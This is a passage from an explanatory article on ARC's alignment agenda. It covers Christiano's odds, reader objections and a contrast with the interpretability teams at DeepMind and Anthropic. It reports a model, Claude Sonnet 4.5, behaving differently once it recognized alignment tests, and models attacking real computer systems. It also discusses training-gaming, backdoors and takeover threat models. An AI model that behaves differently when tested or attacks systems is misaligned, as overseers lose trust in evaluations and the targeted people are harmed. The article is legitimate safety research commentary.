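| Odds of success | 25–50% for a strategy with no known failure story | About 10% for the most ambitious goals |
| When failure should show | By the end of 2022 | Possibly within 6–12 months |

The two columns give odds for different achievements. A strategy with no known failure story could exist entirely on paper, while the 2026 goals require working methods for real models. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean Christiano has lost confidence.

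The first deadline passed without a solution to ELK, and ARC changed its approach. ARC could change it again, but failure would now be harder to overlook. The small networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection are an early test. Chess programs might be a later one, though Christiano expects explaining one to be about as hard as explaining a language model.

A precise target also makes it easier to check a claim that someone has reached it. According to an AI-written summary posted by one commenter, a tool had calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. The result, 0.953019, matched a sampled figure to six decimal places. But the last decimal of the sampled figure is mostly noise unless the sample had more than about 100 billion runs, and an independent calculation wouldn't reproduce that noise. The tool may have sorted the errors in a sample instead of predicting them.

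These tests also have a drawback, because they are less directly about alignment than the vaguer failure stories were. An estimator could beat sampling on every random network and still be useless against a deceptive model.

### Whether "worst case" still fits

ARC still wants methods that don't depend on how a model happens to generalize. Christiano told a commenter that he mainly cares that ARC's methods would probably work even if competitive training always produced training-gaming. People pursuing other approaches, he said, are betting that developers can change how a model generalizes by adjusting details without reducing performance much. He would also still test a finished algorithm as the breaker used to, against an imagined model that is trying to get a low loss, including one that does so as part of a plan to take over.

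The mathematics is also still partly worst-case, since the matching sampling principle with advice is a claim about every possible setting of a network's weights.

But the agenda as a whole is a bet that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. Christiano thinks it is more likely than not that they are, in which case ARC has nothing to offer. The label "worst-case" therefore describes the standard for a finished method better than the search for one.

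A developer who relies on good generalization may see no sign of trouble until after deployment, whereas ARC's estimates, if they are bad, should disagree with sampling on questions that sampling can answer. This check doesn't cover the rare events ARC cares about most, so even with a good record on common behaviour, ARC would still depend partly on luck.

Christiano now also thinks that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, that it should make up the large majority of alignment work, and that new methods like ARC's deserve only a small part of the effort.

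### Objections in the comments

One commenter found it strange to give existing methods a 70–80% chance of lasting when, as Christiano wrote, today's models aren't aligned. To this commenter, "alignment techniques" mostly meant more reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. As far as the commenter could tell, recent cybersecurity incidents had happened at roughly similar rates in all models, even though their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.

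Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Existing systems fall short of what people want, but he doesn't expect them to take over, and he thinks developers could push the same methods much further. The commenter still thought the case for this was very weak. If the commenter is right, the 20–30% figure is too low, which makes a backup more valuable.

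Christiano raised a more damaging objection himself. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that an AI takes over anyway because developers implement them badly. He called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, since an extra researcher might do more good by improving the implementation. Another reader asked how this fitted with an overall takeover risk of only 20–30%. He answered that even if existing methods fail, people might still avoid a takeover by finding new ones or by agreeing not to build AI they can't control. So the argument for ARC is about where the next few researchers should work, and it depends on how few already work on a backup.

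In the most philosophical objection, a commenter argued that no account of a model's computation can settle what counts as aligned. Whether an employee acted as a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager had misunderstood, the effects on other people and whether there was time to ask, and the employee may be unaware of all of these. Following an instruction exactly can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the commenter doubted that a model's weights contain anything that distinguishes the two cases.

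Christiano concedes part of this in his replies to other readers. ARC's explanations would never contain a statement such as "the model isn't trying to play chess well". The estimator would just give the model a lower probability of winning in games where it isn't trying. People would have to choose which questions to ask, and the explanation wouldn't show them which ones matter. For now ARC works on questions about computations, which have exact meanings. Later it wants to refer to things like the presence of a diamond through the regularities they cause, but Christiano says his account of how to do that is far from complete.

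ARC's narrow aim weakens this objection, because ruling out an AI that seizes power doesn't require saying exactly what a manager wanted. The objection is much stronger against the idea that explanations could make an AI good at serving people in general, but ARC doesn't promise that.

Christiano also addressed why a model couldn't learn to game the explanation instead of the test. He answered that a model can control its behaviour in training to look just like the desired model, whereas a mechanistic loss would depend on how the model thinks. Because of ARC's result on obfuscated backdoors, this answer can't rely on the finished weights alone. It needs ARC's plan to record structure as training creates it.

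Someone else pointed out that greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems perform a task might help developers build more efficient systems. ARC's proposal to use a compressed version of the network as advice raises this risk quite directly.

### Interpretability teams make the opposite choice

While ARC aimed for complete explanations, two of the best-known interpretability teams were moving away from them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. In 2024 it had worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people may be able to interpret. The rewritten activations never matched the originals closely, and the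 team didn't know how close a match it needed or what a closer one would make possible.

Nanda and colleagues learned more from practical tests. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misbehaviour in some alignment tests, because it recognized them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues concluded that partial understanding can be enough, and that researchers should try the simplest method first and judge it on a task that matters for safety.

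A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand networks fully, but this had proved difficult, and it now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can rely less on reading what they write. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and people investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking". Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

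Christiano has some sympathy with these decisions. He thinks full interpretability and ARC's agenda are both extremely hard, and he understands why people prefer more practical work. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't want everyone to stop. The two sides disagree mainly about what the next researcher should do. Short timelines favour the pragmatists, since a monitor that works next year is useful even if superintelligence arrives soon afterwards. But short timelines also make it more likely that systems the monitors can't handle will arrive before anyone has a replacement.

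Nanda and colleagues differ more sharply from ARC on how to measure progress. They want to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks rather than by its approximation error, which is ARC's main measure. ARC's methods haven't yet helped with any safety problem in a deployed model. ARC's benchmark does avoid one fault they found in their own work, because sampling gives ARC a definite level of accuracy to reach. So far, though, ARC has only theoretical arguments that reaching that level would help anyone control a real model.
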